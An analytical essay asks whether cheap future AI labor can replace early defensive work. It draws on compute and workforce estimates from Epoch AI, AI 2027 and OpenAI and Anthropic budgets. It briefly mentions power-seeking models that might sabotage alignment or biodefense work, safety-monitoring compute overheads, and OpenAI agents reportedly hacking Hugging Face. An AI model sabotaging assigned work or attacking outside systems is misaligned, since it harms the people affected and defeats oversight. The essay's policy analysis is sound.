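# Scarce AI labor and the case for early defensive work

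## The assumption that later AI labor will be cheap and available

AI labor is the useful work that people get from running AI models, such as code, proofs, security audits, literature searches and computational experiments. Analysts measure it in the hours a skilled person would need to do the same work, or in completed tasks when those hours are unknown. Many people who plan for dangerous AI leave much of the defensive work to future models. Defensive work is whatever lowers the risk from advanced AI or its misuse, such as alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), fixing insecure software and protecting against biological attack. These planners also tend to assume that AI labor will be cheap and plentiful by the time anyone needs it.

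A trained model is a file of numbers that can be copied for almost nothing, but running it, which engineers call inference, ties up specialised chips for as long as the model works. The amount of AI labor therefore depends on how much compute (computing power, counted in chips, chip-hours or money) is available and how much of it an hour of work uses. A developer that gives chips to defensive work cannot use them at the same time to train its next model or serve paying customers. The value of the best such alternative is the opportunity cost of the defensive work.

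The supply of AI labor has grown fast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that the compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold. If all of that growth went into running more copies of an equally able model, the "AI population" would rise 25-fold a year. Their price evidence starts with GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in late 2022. By early 2025, a model with a better score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, cost about $0.04. But the 25-fold figure holds ability fixed, and the price comparison fixes it at the level of an old model. Defenders who need the best current model cannot buy it at that price, and MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that practical applications mostly use models close to the public frontier.

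AI labor matters most in the critical period, when AI can greatly speed up research, including research on AI itself, but defenses against the resulting dangers are not yet in place. Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calls this period "crunch time" in an interview published in February 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. She says it begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research at the leading company. Progress that people had expected to take ten or more years might then take one or two years, or six months, and by default there might be about twelve months before AI systems become too powerful to control. Others doubt this, including the philosopher Toby Ord, who told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improving AI probably will not set off such an explosion. Slower progress would allow more time to build defenses,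 but it would not settle who gets the AI labor.

### The case for waiting

Five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out the logic of waiting in 1999, half in jest. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. Take a job that needs N months on today's machine. Someone who waits s months, buys a new machine and only then begins will finish after

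s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

Waiting to start a job shorter than about 26 months only makes it finish later. A longer job has an optimal waiting time. For example, a 41-month computation finishes about three months sooner if its owner waits a year before starting it.

The case for waiting is far stronger for AI labor. If its cost falls tenfold a year, the same algebra gives a threshold of about five months instead of 26, and waiting shortens any job longer than that. A job that would take two years at today's rate would finish soonest if it started after eight months, ending in the fourteenth month instead of the twenty-fourth. Even with a much smaller improvement, the eight-month wait would save time as long as work per dollar rose by more than half over that period. With no improvement, the job would end in month 32.

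The analogy is imperfect because the astronomers keep the same machine once they have bought it, whereas a buyer of AI labor can switch to a newer model halfway through. Someone who starts today, spends the same amount each month and keeps switching will finish no later than someone who waits. Waiting saves only money, because a fixed sum buys more work later. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that a defender should keep the whole budget until the last moment at which the work can still help, when everyone else will probably want the chips too.

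The case for leaving work to later AI rests on aim as well as price, because later work may be better directed. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that specific research done today could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. The researcher may pick the wrong risk or approach, do what others would have done anyway, or work on something that later tools make easy. Ord was writing about human effort over decades, before today's language models, and his point about tools has become stronger since. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon speed it up dramatically, a manual search for drug candidates today matters only until then, after which AI will produce far more. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports a blunter claim, occasionally heard,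 that most of the relevant safety work will happen at crunch time and present work is marginal. The post grants that this claim has a certain logic but treats it as a likely symptom of having too few ideas.

People who leave some work to later AI can do other things in the meantime, some of which are worth more if done early. Ord lists finding out which direction to take, building skills and recruiting others, and thinks it plausible that such work is worth ten times as much now as later. Cotra would have people start on work that inherently takes years, such as stockpiling protective equipment or making the public familiar with the idea of a treaty that slows AI down. The strongest form of the argument is therefore that doing by hand what a model will soon do in minutes takes time away from work that only people can begin today.

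### Abundance in total, scarcity in use

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from the research nonprofit Forethought, makes this argument and also begins to answer it. It advises readers to "plan for a world with abundant cognition", in which methods that once took far too much labor become practical. For example, a contact-tracing app could work out separate advice for each person, and a safety team could assess how many possible changes to a model would each affect alignment before choosing one. The essay argues that some current work will soon be obsolete, and that people can turn to something else where it is realistic to wait and have a task done cheaply later.

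Yet the same essay urges people to persuade company leaders, governments and other influential actors to invest compute in applications that reduce risk. As AI takes over research, the division of compute will increasingly determine which fields advance. According to Forethought, automated alignment research could turn a functionally impossible task into a matter of "devoting enough compute to it". That would be an enormous gain, but someone would still have to provide the compute. The essay also argues for acting quickly, because when AI is advancing fast, a small speed-up may be enough to bring a protective capability into use before the dangerous capability it counters. Outsiders may be able to speed up applications the market already wants by only weeks or months, but neglected ones by perhaps many months or even years.

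The two pieces of advice are compatible because AI labor could become abundant overall and still be scarce in biodefense. Society spends little of its income on biodefense today, as Cotra remarked to 80,000 Hours, because people would rather pay for other things, and AI speeds up the production of whatever they do want to pay for.

Cotra proposes that once there is clear evidence that the critical period has begun, society should redirect as much AI labor as it can from making better AI to protecting itself against the next generations of AI. Models could work on alignment, find and patch flaws in critical software before attackers with similar models find them, speed up the detection of new pathogens and the design of countermeasures, and help governments find agreements that several sides can accept. Cotra thinks of this as a dial, with a wide range between the default, where nearly all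 AI labor goes into better models and more chips, and a complete pause, where none of it does. Redirection also gives society a plan for what to do during a pause. She finds versions of the idea in the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Critics think it sounds crazy to expect AI to solve problems that AI creates. Cotra replies that criminals got cars but so did the police, and that computers make possible both hacking and the automated search for weaknesses. Her reply is persuasive about technology in general but weaker about this case, as she partly concedes, because the police had decades to adapt and defenders may have a year. She also concedes that the models may themselves be untrustworthy. A power-seeking model would have as much reason to botch biodefense as alignment research. People would have to check its work, which slows everything down, or skip the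 checks and accept the danger. Because checking also uses compute, an hour of *useful* AI work takes more compute than an hour of output.

### Five conditions

For later AI labor to replace early defensive work, five things have to hold together.

The assumption holds only if enough AI labor exists later. The test of this supply condition is how many AI workers a developer could run, which the research institute Epoch AI and the scenario *AI 2027* have estimated.

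For the assumption to hold, enough of the later AI labor must go to defense. Cotra expects the share going to defense to be tiny unless companies make firmer commitments. The evidence is how OpenAI and Anthropic use their compute and what happened to OpenAI's promise to reserve 20% of its compute for alignment research.

Defenders who don't work for an AI developer need permission to use its models. Cotra bets that the leading companies will be within about a month of each other at the start of the critical period, so competition will force them to sell to anyone who can pay. A company far ahead of its rivals could keep its best model to itself. Developers may also refuse access because a model is dangerous, since one that finds software flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers. The contest over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tests whether outside defenders can get access,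 as do the other strong models that developers withheld, limited or suspended in 2026.

They must also be able to afford AI labor. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a developer will weigh any sale against using the same chips to train more powerful AI. The price of an hour of AI labor can therefore rise even as the cost of producing it falls. The compute shortage of 2026 shows how much scarcity can raise prices. Cotra suggests that funders hedge against expensive compute by owning chips, or shares in companies such as the chip designer Nvidia, though they would still have to negotiate access to the newest models. Schemes for buying or reserving AI labor in advance are meant to secure both a price and permission to use the models.

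The last condition is that AI labor arrives long enough before the danger to finish the job. Cotra's plan needs a window of at least about six months, and it fails if AI goes from useful to uncontrollable within days or weeks. It could also fail if abilities arrive in the wrong order. Models might become superb at AI research and little else, or learn to design viruses before they can design countermeasures. She expects them to do best where success is quick to check, as in programming, and worse at philosophy, negotiation and policy. Much safety research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, which is encouraging. But factories are slow to build even with good plans, and some theoretical problems take several insights in sequence, so a hundred models working in parallel would still have to wait for each step.

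Other opportunities are available only for a limited time. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the United States and China could agree to share the benefits of superintelligence while neither knows who will build it first, but that the winner would have no reason to agree afterwards. They accept waiting in some cases, such as nanotechnology, which they think will probably come so late that preparing for it now has limited value. Comparing a software-security project started early with the same project started late shows how the timing condition applies.

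### Two routes to AI labor

How the conditions bite depends on where the defender sits. Inside a developer, managers allocate compute, and

defensive AI labor = inference compute × defensive share ÷ compute per hour of work.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a million chip-hours a day for inference and gives 2% of them to defense, and its AI needs four chip-hours to do an hour of human work. Its defensive teams get 5,000 hours of work a day, the equivalent of 625 people working eight-hour days. If better software then halves the compute needed per hour of work, but defense's share falls to 0.5%, the teams get only 2,500 hours a day.

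Faster growth in the supply of AI labor could hide such a cut. If the total rose 25-fold in a year, work whose share fell by three quarters would still get about six times as many hours. The extra hours would speed up repairs to a fixed body of insecure software. But alignment research has to keep pace with capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful, and it would fall behind if capabilities research kept its full share and grew 25-fold.

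Outside the developer, defenders buy:

purchased AI labor = budget ÷ price per hour of work, up to the quota, and zero without permission.

The quota is the cap on how much a permitted user may draw from a model in a given time. A security group with $50,000 a month could pay for 10,000 hours of equivalent work at $5 per hour. If its quota is 4,000 hours, it can spend only $20,000 on that model, and halving the price would not get it more hours. If the price rose to $20, the budget would become the limit, at 2,500 hours. Without permission, the group can't use that model at any price. It has to use a weaker one or an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone with enough chips can run.

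Both formulas give a rate, which a defender has to compare with the time available. At 4,000 hours a month, an audit that needs 20,000 hours takes five months, so a defender with a year's warning can finish it comfortably but one with three months' warning can't.

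## How many AI workers a developer could run: estimates by Epoch AI and AI 2027

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), Denain, Ho and Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's chips could stand in for. They divided the tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a day by the tokens that a person "processes" in a working day of reading, thinking and writing. Nobody knows either number precisely, and the estimate depends heavily on both.

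### Tokens per day and tokens per worker

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI's fleet was equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. About 44% of the fleet, or 480,000 H100s, was running models, while the rest trained them or ran experiments. Chips rarely reach their rated speed during inference, so Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% of it, which allows about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, probably uses between 50 and 300 billion of its parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. Each token therefore takes 100 to 600 billion operations, and the fleet could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

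An estimate based on usage gives a similar total. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and software that calls the model directly adds a quarter as much, for a total of 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. Google reported 35 trillion a day across its own models, which suggests this estimate is about the right size.

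The number of tokens in a day of human work is much less certain. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. At that rate OpenAI had 80 million digital workers, but this assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. A second estimate instead uses software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. A full day's work would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

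Epoch AI's median estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. In their abstract, Denain and colleagues write of "tens of millions", which is well inside the interval but above the median. An older method, which divides OpenAI's compute by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, yields only about 100,000 workers. They call that roughly 500 times smaller than their own estimate, which also fits a figure of 50 million better than 7 million. It seems safest to take 7 million as the central figure and to trust it to within about a factor of ten at best.

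The estimate covers only tasks models can already do. An hour of debugging that GPT-5 can handle counts as an hour of work and costs $1 to $10, where a software engineer might charge $50 to $100. A problem GPT-5 can't solve adds nothing to the count, however many chips are used on it. The estimate also includes every chip OpenAI used for inference, although OpenAI was already using those chips to serve ChatGPT users.

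OpenAI has more chips now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100 equivalents for December 2025, and about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to inference. If nothing else had changed, 7 million workers would have become nearly 13 million. But the number of tokens a chip can produce depends heavily on how much text the model has to keep in context. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, running on all of the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second, but with prompts of 128,000 tokens they could produce only 500 million. An AI agent working through a large body of code can easily need prompts that long. The full fortyfold drop would cut 13 million workers to little more than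 300,000. It would probably not apply in full, since some of OpenAI's traffic must already have involved long prompts, but even a partial drop could easily cancel out a year's growth in chips.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked out how much compute such a company would have and how it would divide it:

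| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving outside customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean describes this division as "a best guess not an informed forecast", and the 2027 column assumes the scenario's very fast progress. Its logic is that once AI does the research, ideas become plentiful and the company runs short of chips to test them on. Dean keeps the share for running AI researchers at 6% because a larger workforce would not have enough chips for its experiments. In his estimate for late 2027, nearly six chips run experiments for every chip that runs an AI researcher.

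By then the company has the equivalent of 15 million H100s. In his summary, Dean expects it to use 6% of them to run about a million copies of a superintelligent model, each at 50 times human thinking speed. His detailed table has only 600,000 copies, each at 430 tokens a second. The speeds agree, because Epoch AI's 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day is about eight tokens a second, and 430 is about 50 times that.

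The detailed figures imply about 22 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than the 19 trillion that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in October 2025. The forecast workforce is much more capable than the existing one because Dean assumes that each token comes from a far better researcher. If the models are not that good by late 2027, the million copies could do less than forecast, even if the chips arrive on time.

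A company can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. A chip has to hold the model and the working memory of every copy it runs, and moving this data takes time. In Dean's example, a thousand of the specialized inference chips he expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies are 30 times quicker, but together they produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens. When each step of a research project depends on the one before, finishing sooner means giving up most of the workforce.

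Dean gives alignment research 3% of the compute for the company's internal work (synthetic data, experiments and AI researchers), or just under 2% of all its compute. If the same 3% applied to the AI researchers, 18,000 of the 600,000 copies would work on alignment. At 50 times human speed, they would be an enormous research field by today's standards, but the other 582,000 copies would be making AI more powerful.

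### How the forecast has fared

AI computing power has grown roughly as Dean forecast. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the running total, while Dean had forecast a share of about 9% for the leading company. Some outside analysts expect OpenAI's data centers to draw 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That would give OpenAI roughly 7 million H100 equivalents, about four times as many as a year earlier, which matches Dean's forecast for early 2027.

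His division of the compute looks less accurate so far. He assigned only 30% to outside customers in 2025, but OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference that year. He expects the customers' share to fall in 2027, partly because the company will delay releasing its best models, which is harder to do in a close race. AI Futures Project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put the top American companies zero to two months apart, compared with three to nine months in *AI 2027*.

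The models have improved more slowly than in the scenario. In that grading, from February 2026, compute growth was mostly on pace, but the measured quantities as a whole were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed. AI was speeding up AI research less than the forecasters had expected, partly because they had overestimated its effect at the start. By August 2026 AI Futures Project had raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted speed, an AI that a developer would choose to keep over its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027, a few months later than in the scenario. The group estimates that AI would have to make programmers about 20 times as productive to reach that point, and one of its authors gives a median estimate of a doubling for the present. The forecasters graded themselves, partly using surveys in which employees judge how much AI helps them.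 The evidence so far supports the forecast of a million copies in late 2027 better on chips than on model progress.

### Few experts and many assistants

Earlier forecasters reasoned that the compute used to train a frontier model could afterwards run tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents. If so, developers could run very many copies of the first AI to match top human experts as soon as it was trained. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a reason to doubt this in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, written around the end of 2024. Models such as OpenAI's o3 can do better on hard problems when they compute for longer before answering, so a developer can get better performance from a model by spending more to run it. If this works well enough, expert-level performance will appear first in a version that is very expensive to run.

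His example assumes that the first such AI costs ten times as much as a human expert. An expert costs $300 an hour, so the AI costs $3,000. He expects a leading developer to have $15 million worth of compute an hour about three years on, having started from the $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024 and tripled it each year. An AI can also work around the clock, which he counts as four hours for every hour a person works. The developer could then run

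$15,000,000 ÷ $3,000 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents.

This estimate uses the whole compute budget, leaving nothing for training, experiments or customers. His projected spending has held up so far. Epoch AI reports about $16 billion for OpenAI in 2025 and a planned $50 billion for 2026. With the 2026 budget, the same calculation gives about 7,600 experts.

Epoch AI's estimate shrinks in the same way when tasks take more computation. In the table, OpenAI's output stays at 19 trillion tokens a day, but every task takes a hundred times as much computation.

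| Basis of the estimate | Tokens per day of human work | Workers | Workers at 100 times the compute per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million | 800,000 |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million | 240,000 |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million | 24,000 |
| Combined median | – | 7 million | 70,000 |

A hundredfold rise is plausible. Greenblatt's expert costs $3,000 an hour, at least 300 times as much as an hour of debugging by GPT-5, although the prices come from different dates and the expert's work is much harder. A developer could also give 10% of its tokens to the expensive work and the rest to the cheap work, which would give it 7,000 experts and 6.3 million ordinary workers.

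How long experts stay scarce depends on how quickly AI becomes more efficient. Greenblatt notes that GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and perhaps as capable, and came out roughly a year and a half later, so efficiency had improved about 20-fold a year. If AI speeds up research and the rate rises to 50-fold, 20,000 experts become a million after a year. In reply to a commenter, he said the scarce phase might plausibly last three months or less. That would take much faster progress than 50-fold a year, which turns 20,000 experts into only about 53,000 in three months. Losing either three months or a year to scarcity would hurt defenders if Cotra is right that they may have only about twelve months. Because the efficiency gains would have to come from AI research, a developer would have a strong reason to assign its first experts to that research.

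The commenter suggested that a three-month shortage would hardly change the strategic outcome. Greenblatt disagreed because, once costs fall, the money that used to buy an expert may buy something substantially better than any human. By the time expert-level labor is abundant, a small supply of superhuman labor may already exist. Outside defenders could then have plenty of AI experts and still face systems cleverer than their own.

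He also concedes that running experts may be a poor use of the chips. It could be more valuable to spend less compute on each task and finish more tasks, depending on how quickly the returns to extra compute diminish.

### From headcount to defensive work

The total number of AI workers is unlikely to limit defensive work that existing models can do. One percent of Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million would be 70,000 workers, compared with about 10,000 employees at all the frontier AI companies combined. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, 1% would be 4,000 workers, which is still a lot for checking old code for known kinds of flaws, provided that a developer allocates the chips to this work.

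Expert research labor could still be scarce, even with a compute budget that sounds abundant. Suppose a developer could run 20,000 AI workers at the level of top experts on its whole compute budget, as in Greenblatt's example, but divided that budget as Dean forecasts. The 6% for AI researchers would run 1,200 of them, and if 3% of those worked on alignment, there would be 36. This estimate combines two speculative forecasts and could be wrong by a wide margin.

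More workers also don't produce proportionally more research. A second factory can double the output of goods, but a second research team may have the same idea as the first, which adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that models of technological progress have neglected how well people can divide up research and combine the results. A million copies of one model might be especially prone to duplicating each other's work, since they all start with the same knowledge and habits.

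Experiments impose a limit of their own. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a standard economic formula in which labor can only partly replace compute. If the two carry equal weight and the compute for experiments stays fixed, multiplying research labor by L speeds up progress by a factor of

(½ × L^(−0.2) + ½)^(−5).

Ten times the labor makes research about 2.8 times as fast, a hundred times the labor 6 times, and a thousand times the labor about 10 times. Even unlimited labor would make it at most 32 times as fast, close to the ceiling of about 30 that Forethought derives. The formula describes progress in AI software, and how well it fits is open to dispute. Alignment research that relies on training and testing models would face a similar limit, so a safety team with thousands of AI researchers and few chips for experiments would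 get much less out of them than one would expect from their number. Reading code for flaws needs far fewer experiments and is easy to divide among many workers.

According to a commenter on Greenblatt's post, some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been pessimistic about alignment, also worry that AI will help capabilities research more than alignment research. They expect AI to be good at running many machine-learning experiments quickly, which helps capabilities research, and worse at the long chains of thought that they believe alignment needs. If they are right, the same number of AI workers would help capabilities research more. Defenders could narrow the gap by breaking hard problems into pieces that ordinary models can solve and check, and human experts can start on that now.

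## What OpenAI and Anthropic use their computing power for

A developer that could run millions of AI workers also needs compute to train its next model and serve customers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully discloses how it divides its compute among these uses, but analysts can reconstruct the main divisions from investor documents, leaked accounts and Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its planned stock-market listing.

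### OpenAI's budget

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and about $2 billion on inference for its users. The estimates are based on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which would put the actual cost of research compute in 2024 at $2 billion. Three years would put it at $3 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI adds the two together. The documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, and they presumably leave out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own products.

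*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share spent on final training runs of released models at only 9.6% for OpenAI, compared with 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest pays for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu warn that these are shares of spending. Chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the final runs' share of the actual computation is probably higher. OpenAI's most expensive final run was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated its cost by multiplying the likely number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rent ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, and the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion.

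Alignment experiments need the kind of compute that already takes up most of the R&D budget. Epoch AI's figures put final training runs at about 7% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and all other R&D at more than 60%. Dean had put training runs at 40% and experiments at 4%. The categories don't match exactly, since Dean listed synthetic data separately and may have counted trial runs as training. Even so, experiments were probably competing for chips well before AI had taken over much of the research.

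OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on R&D in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, according to leaked accounts reported by TechSpot. That total includes much besides compute, such as staff. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts R&D compute at about $8 billion, or half of OpenAI's $16.3 billion compute bill that year. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the accounts, which are not an official filing, and the Financial Times verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

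The $8 billion figure may be too low. In the same accounts, $10.59 billion of the R&D spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. If all of that paid for chips, R&D took about 65% of the compute, not half. Some of it may have paid for other things, so R&D seems to have taken between half and two thirds. Nobody has published a split of the $50 billion planned for 2026, but the same proportions would give R&D $25 billion to $33 billion.

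### Anthropic's budget

Epoch AI had to work with second-hand figures for Anthropic in 2025. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models and expected revenue of $4.5 billion with a gross margin of 40%. Such a margin means that delivering the service uses up the other 60% of revenue, so inference cost

$4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion.

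This gives a compute bill of $6.8 billion, three fifths of it for R&D. The method counts the whole cost of delivering the service as inference, although some of that money may have been spent on other things. It also assumes that "training" covers all research compute.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filings*, a Reuters report in Business Standard on the draft prospectus. That is close to the estimated total, about 8% higher, but it does not confirm the estimated split.

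Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the prospectus that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers and at most another 7% to free access to Claude. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, that share was about half. Over that year, spending on R&D and internal use grew fivefold, while spending on serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold, even though customers wanted more compute than Anthropic had.

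| Compute spending | Total | R&D | Serving users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $7 billion | about $5 billion | about $2 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $8 billion to $10.6 billion | the remainder |
| Anthropic, 2025 (estimate) | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least $5.9 billion, including internal use | at most $3.0 billion |

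Claude's work for Anthropic's own researchers is inference, but it falls under R&D and internal use in these figures. The budget therefore doesn't show how much AI labor Anthropic keeps for itself.

### AI labor inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the median member of the company's research organization, ranked by use of AI agents, used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. On OpenAI's chart, the median was roughly $50 a day in April and $150 in June. The blogger Willison (2026) guesses that a jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

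OpenAI also counted 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent running time for every workday of a human researcher. Before June, the agents ran for less time in total than the researchers worked. But running time is a poor measure of AI labor, because an agent may do a day's work in an hour or spend a day on a dead end. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents write code, give technical help and monitor experiments, but do very little high-level planning.

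These agents probably use only a small part of OpenAI's compute. The company does not say how many researchers it has, but their average use must be at least $940 a day, since the top tenth each use $7,000 or more and the next four tenths at least $600. If 2,000 researchers averaged $2,000 a day, they would use $4 million a day, or about 3% of the $137 million a day that a $50 billion annual budget allows. The true cost would be lower, because these figures are based on customers' prices, which normally include a profit. Dean had forecast that running AI researchers would take 4% of compute in 2026. The experiments that the agents help to launch are likely to need far more chips than the agents themselves, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

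Anthropic published its own measurements in September 2026. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from effectively zero in February, and about 30,000 agents work on research and engineering at any time. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so this is nearly six agents per employee.

Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude does at least large chunks of the work on more than 90% of the research, including the 26% it leads. Anthropic says Claude does none of the measured research fully autonomously. The index rates how much of the work Claude does, so the 26% does not mean that research goes 26% faster or that Claude's agents use 26% of the chips.

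### No published split between safety and capabilities

Neither company has published what share of its research compute or AI labor goes to safety. OpenAI sorts its agents' work by phase, from deciding what to study to communicating the results, so code for an alignment experiment and code for making a model more powerful both count as building. Anthropic proposes that developers track how much compute they use for AI research and development. This would help outsiders judge the pace of progress but would not by itself separate safety work from capabilities work.

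The closest published figures are for the compute that developers use to monitor what their AI systems are doing. Anthropic uses 6% to 12% of its compute for safety monitoring, depending on the task. OpenAI says its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute it needs (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Both figures are well above the 2% that Dean forecast.

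Monitoring counts as defensive work because it lowers risk, but the amount needed grows with the activity being monitored. A company that doubles its capabilities research needs about twice as much monitoring, and the extra monitoring doesn't help it learn how to align its next model. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute each agent needs, the same chips yield a sixth fewer hours of agent work, including work on alignment.

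Staff numbers are another rough guide. The business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people in full-time safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 opinion column in Mint. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low, but none offered a better one. Even an exact headcount would be a poor measure of compute, since one alignment researcher may need thousands of chips and another only a laptop.

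OpenAI did reveal a partial split for a few weeks in the summer of 2026. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and shifted resources toward safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Between July 20 and August 6, most of the chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements. This covers only one class of model and one kind of training, at a time when the company needed better controls before it could resume normal work, so it doesn't show the share of computing power OpenAI usually devotes to defense.

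### The opportunity cost of an hour of compute

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the revenue a developer gives up when it assigns chips to defensive work. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion from paying customers and spent $2.38 billion on serving them, or $6.84 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. A year earlier, the figure was $1.14. Because demand exceeds the available compute, moving a dollar's worth of chips from an alignment team to customers might bring in nearly seven dollars.

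The hypothetical AI in the first section needed four chip-hours to do an hour of human work. At $2 per chip-hour, roughly the rent for an H100 in 2024, that much work on alignment costs the developer $8 in rent but about $55 in lost sales. The real loss is probably smaller, since additional customers may pay less than existing ones and cloud companies take a cut of some sales, but it is still much larger than the rent.

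More money would not quickly solve the problem. Anthropic had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit for compute it needs at short notice. A safety team that wants many more chips this month will mostly have to take them from someone else in the company.

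Slower progress on its next model may hurt Anthropic more than lost sales. It puts most of its compute into research and internal use although customers would pay for more, so its managers presumably think the next model is worth more than the extra revenue. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get there. If that is right, Anthropic has to justify every chip it gives to alignment research against the risk of falling behind.

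Competition has affected how OpenAI uses its computing power. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over improving ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks. OpenAI's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers who did not work on language models often had their requests denied or got too little to test their ideas, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

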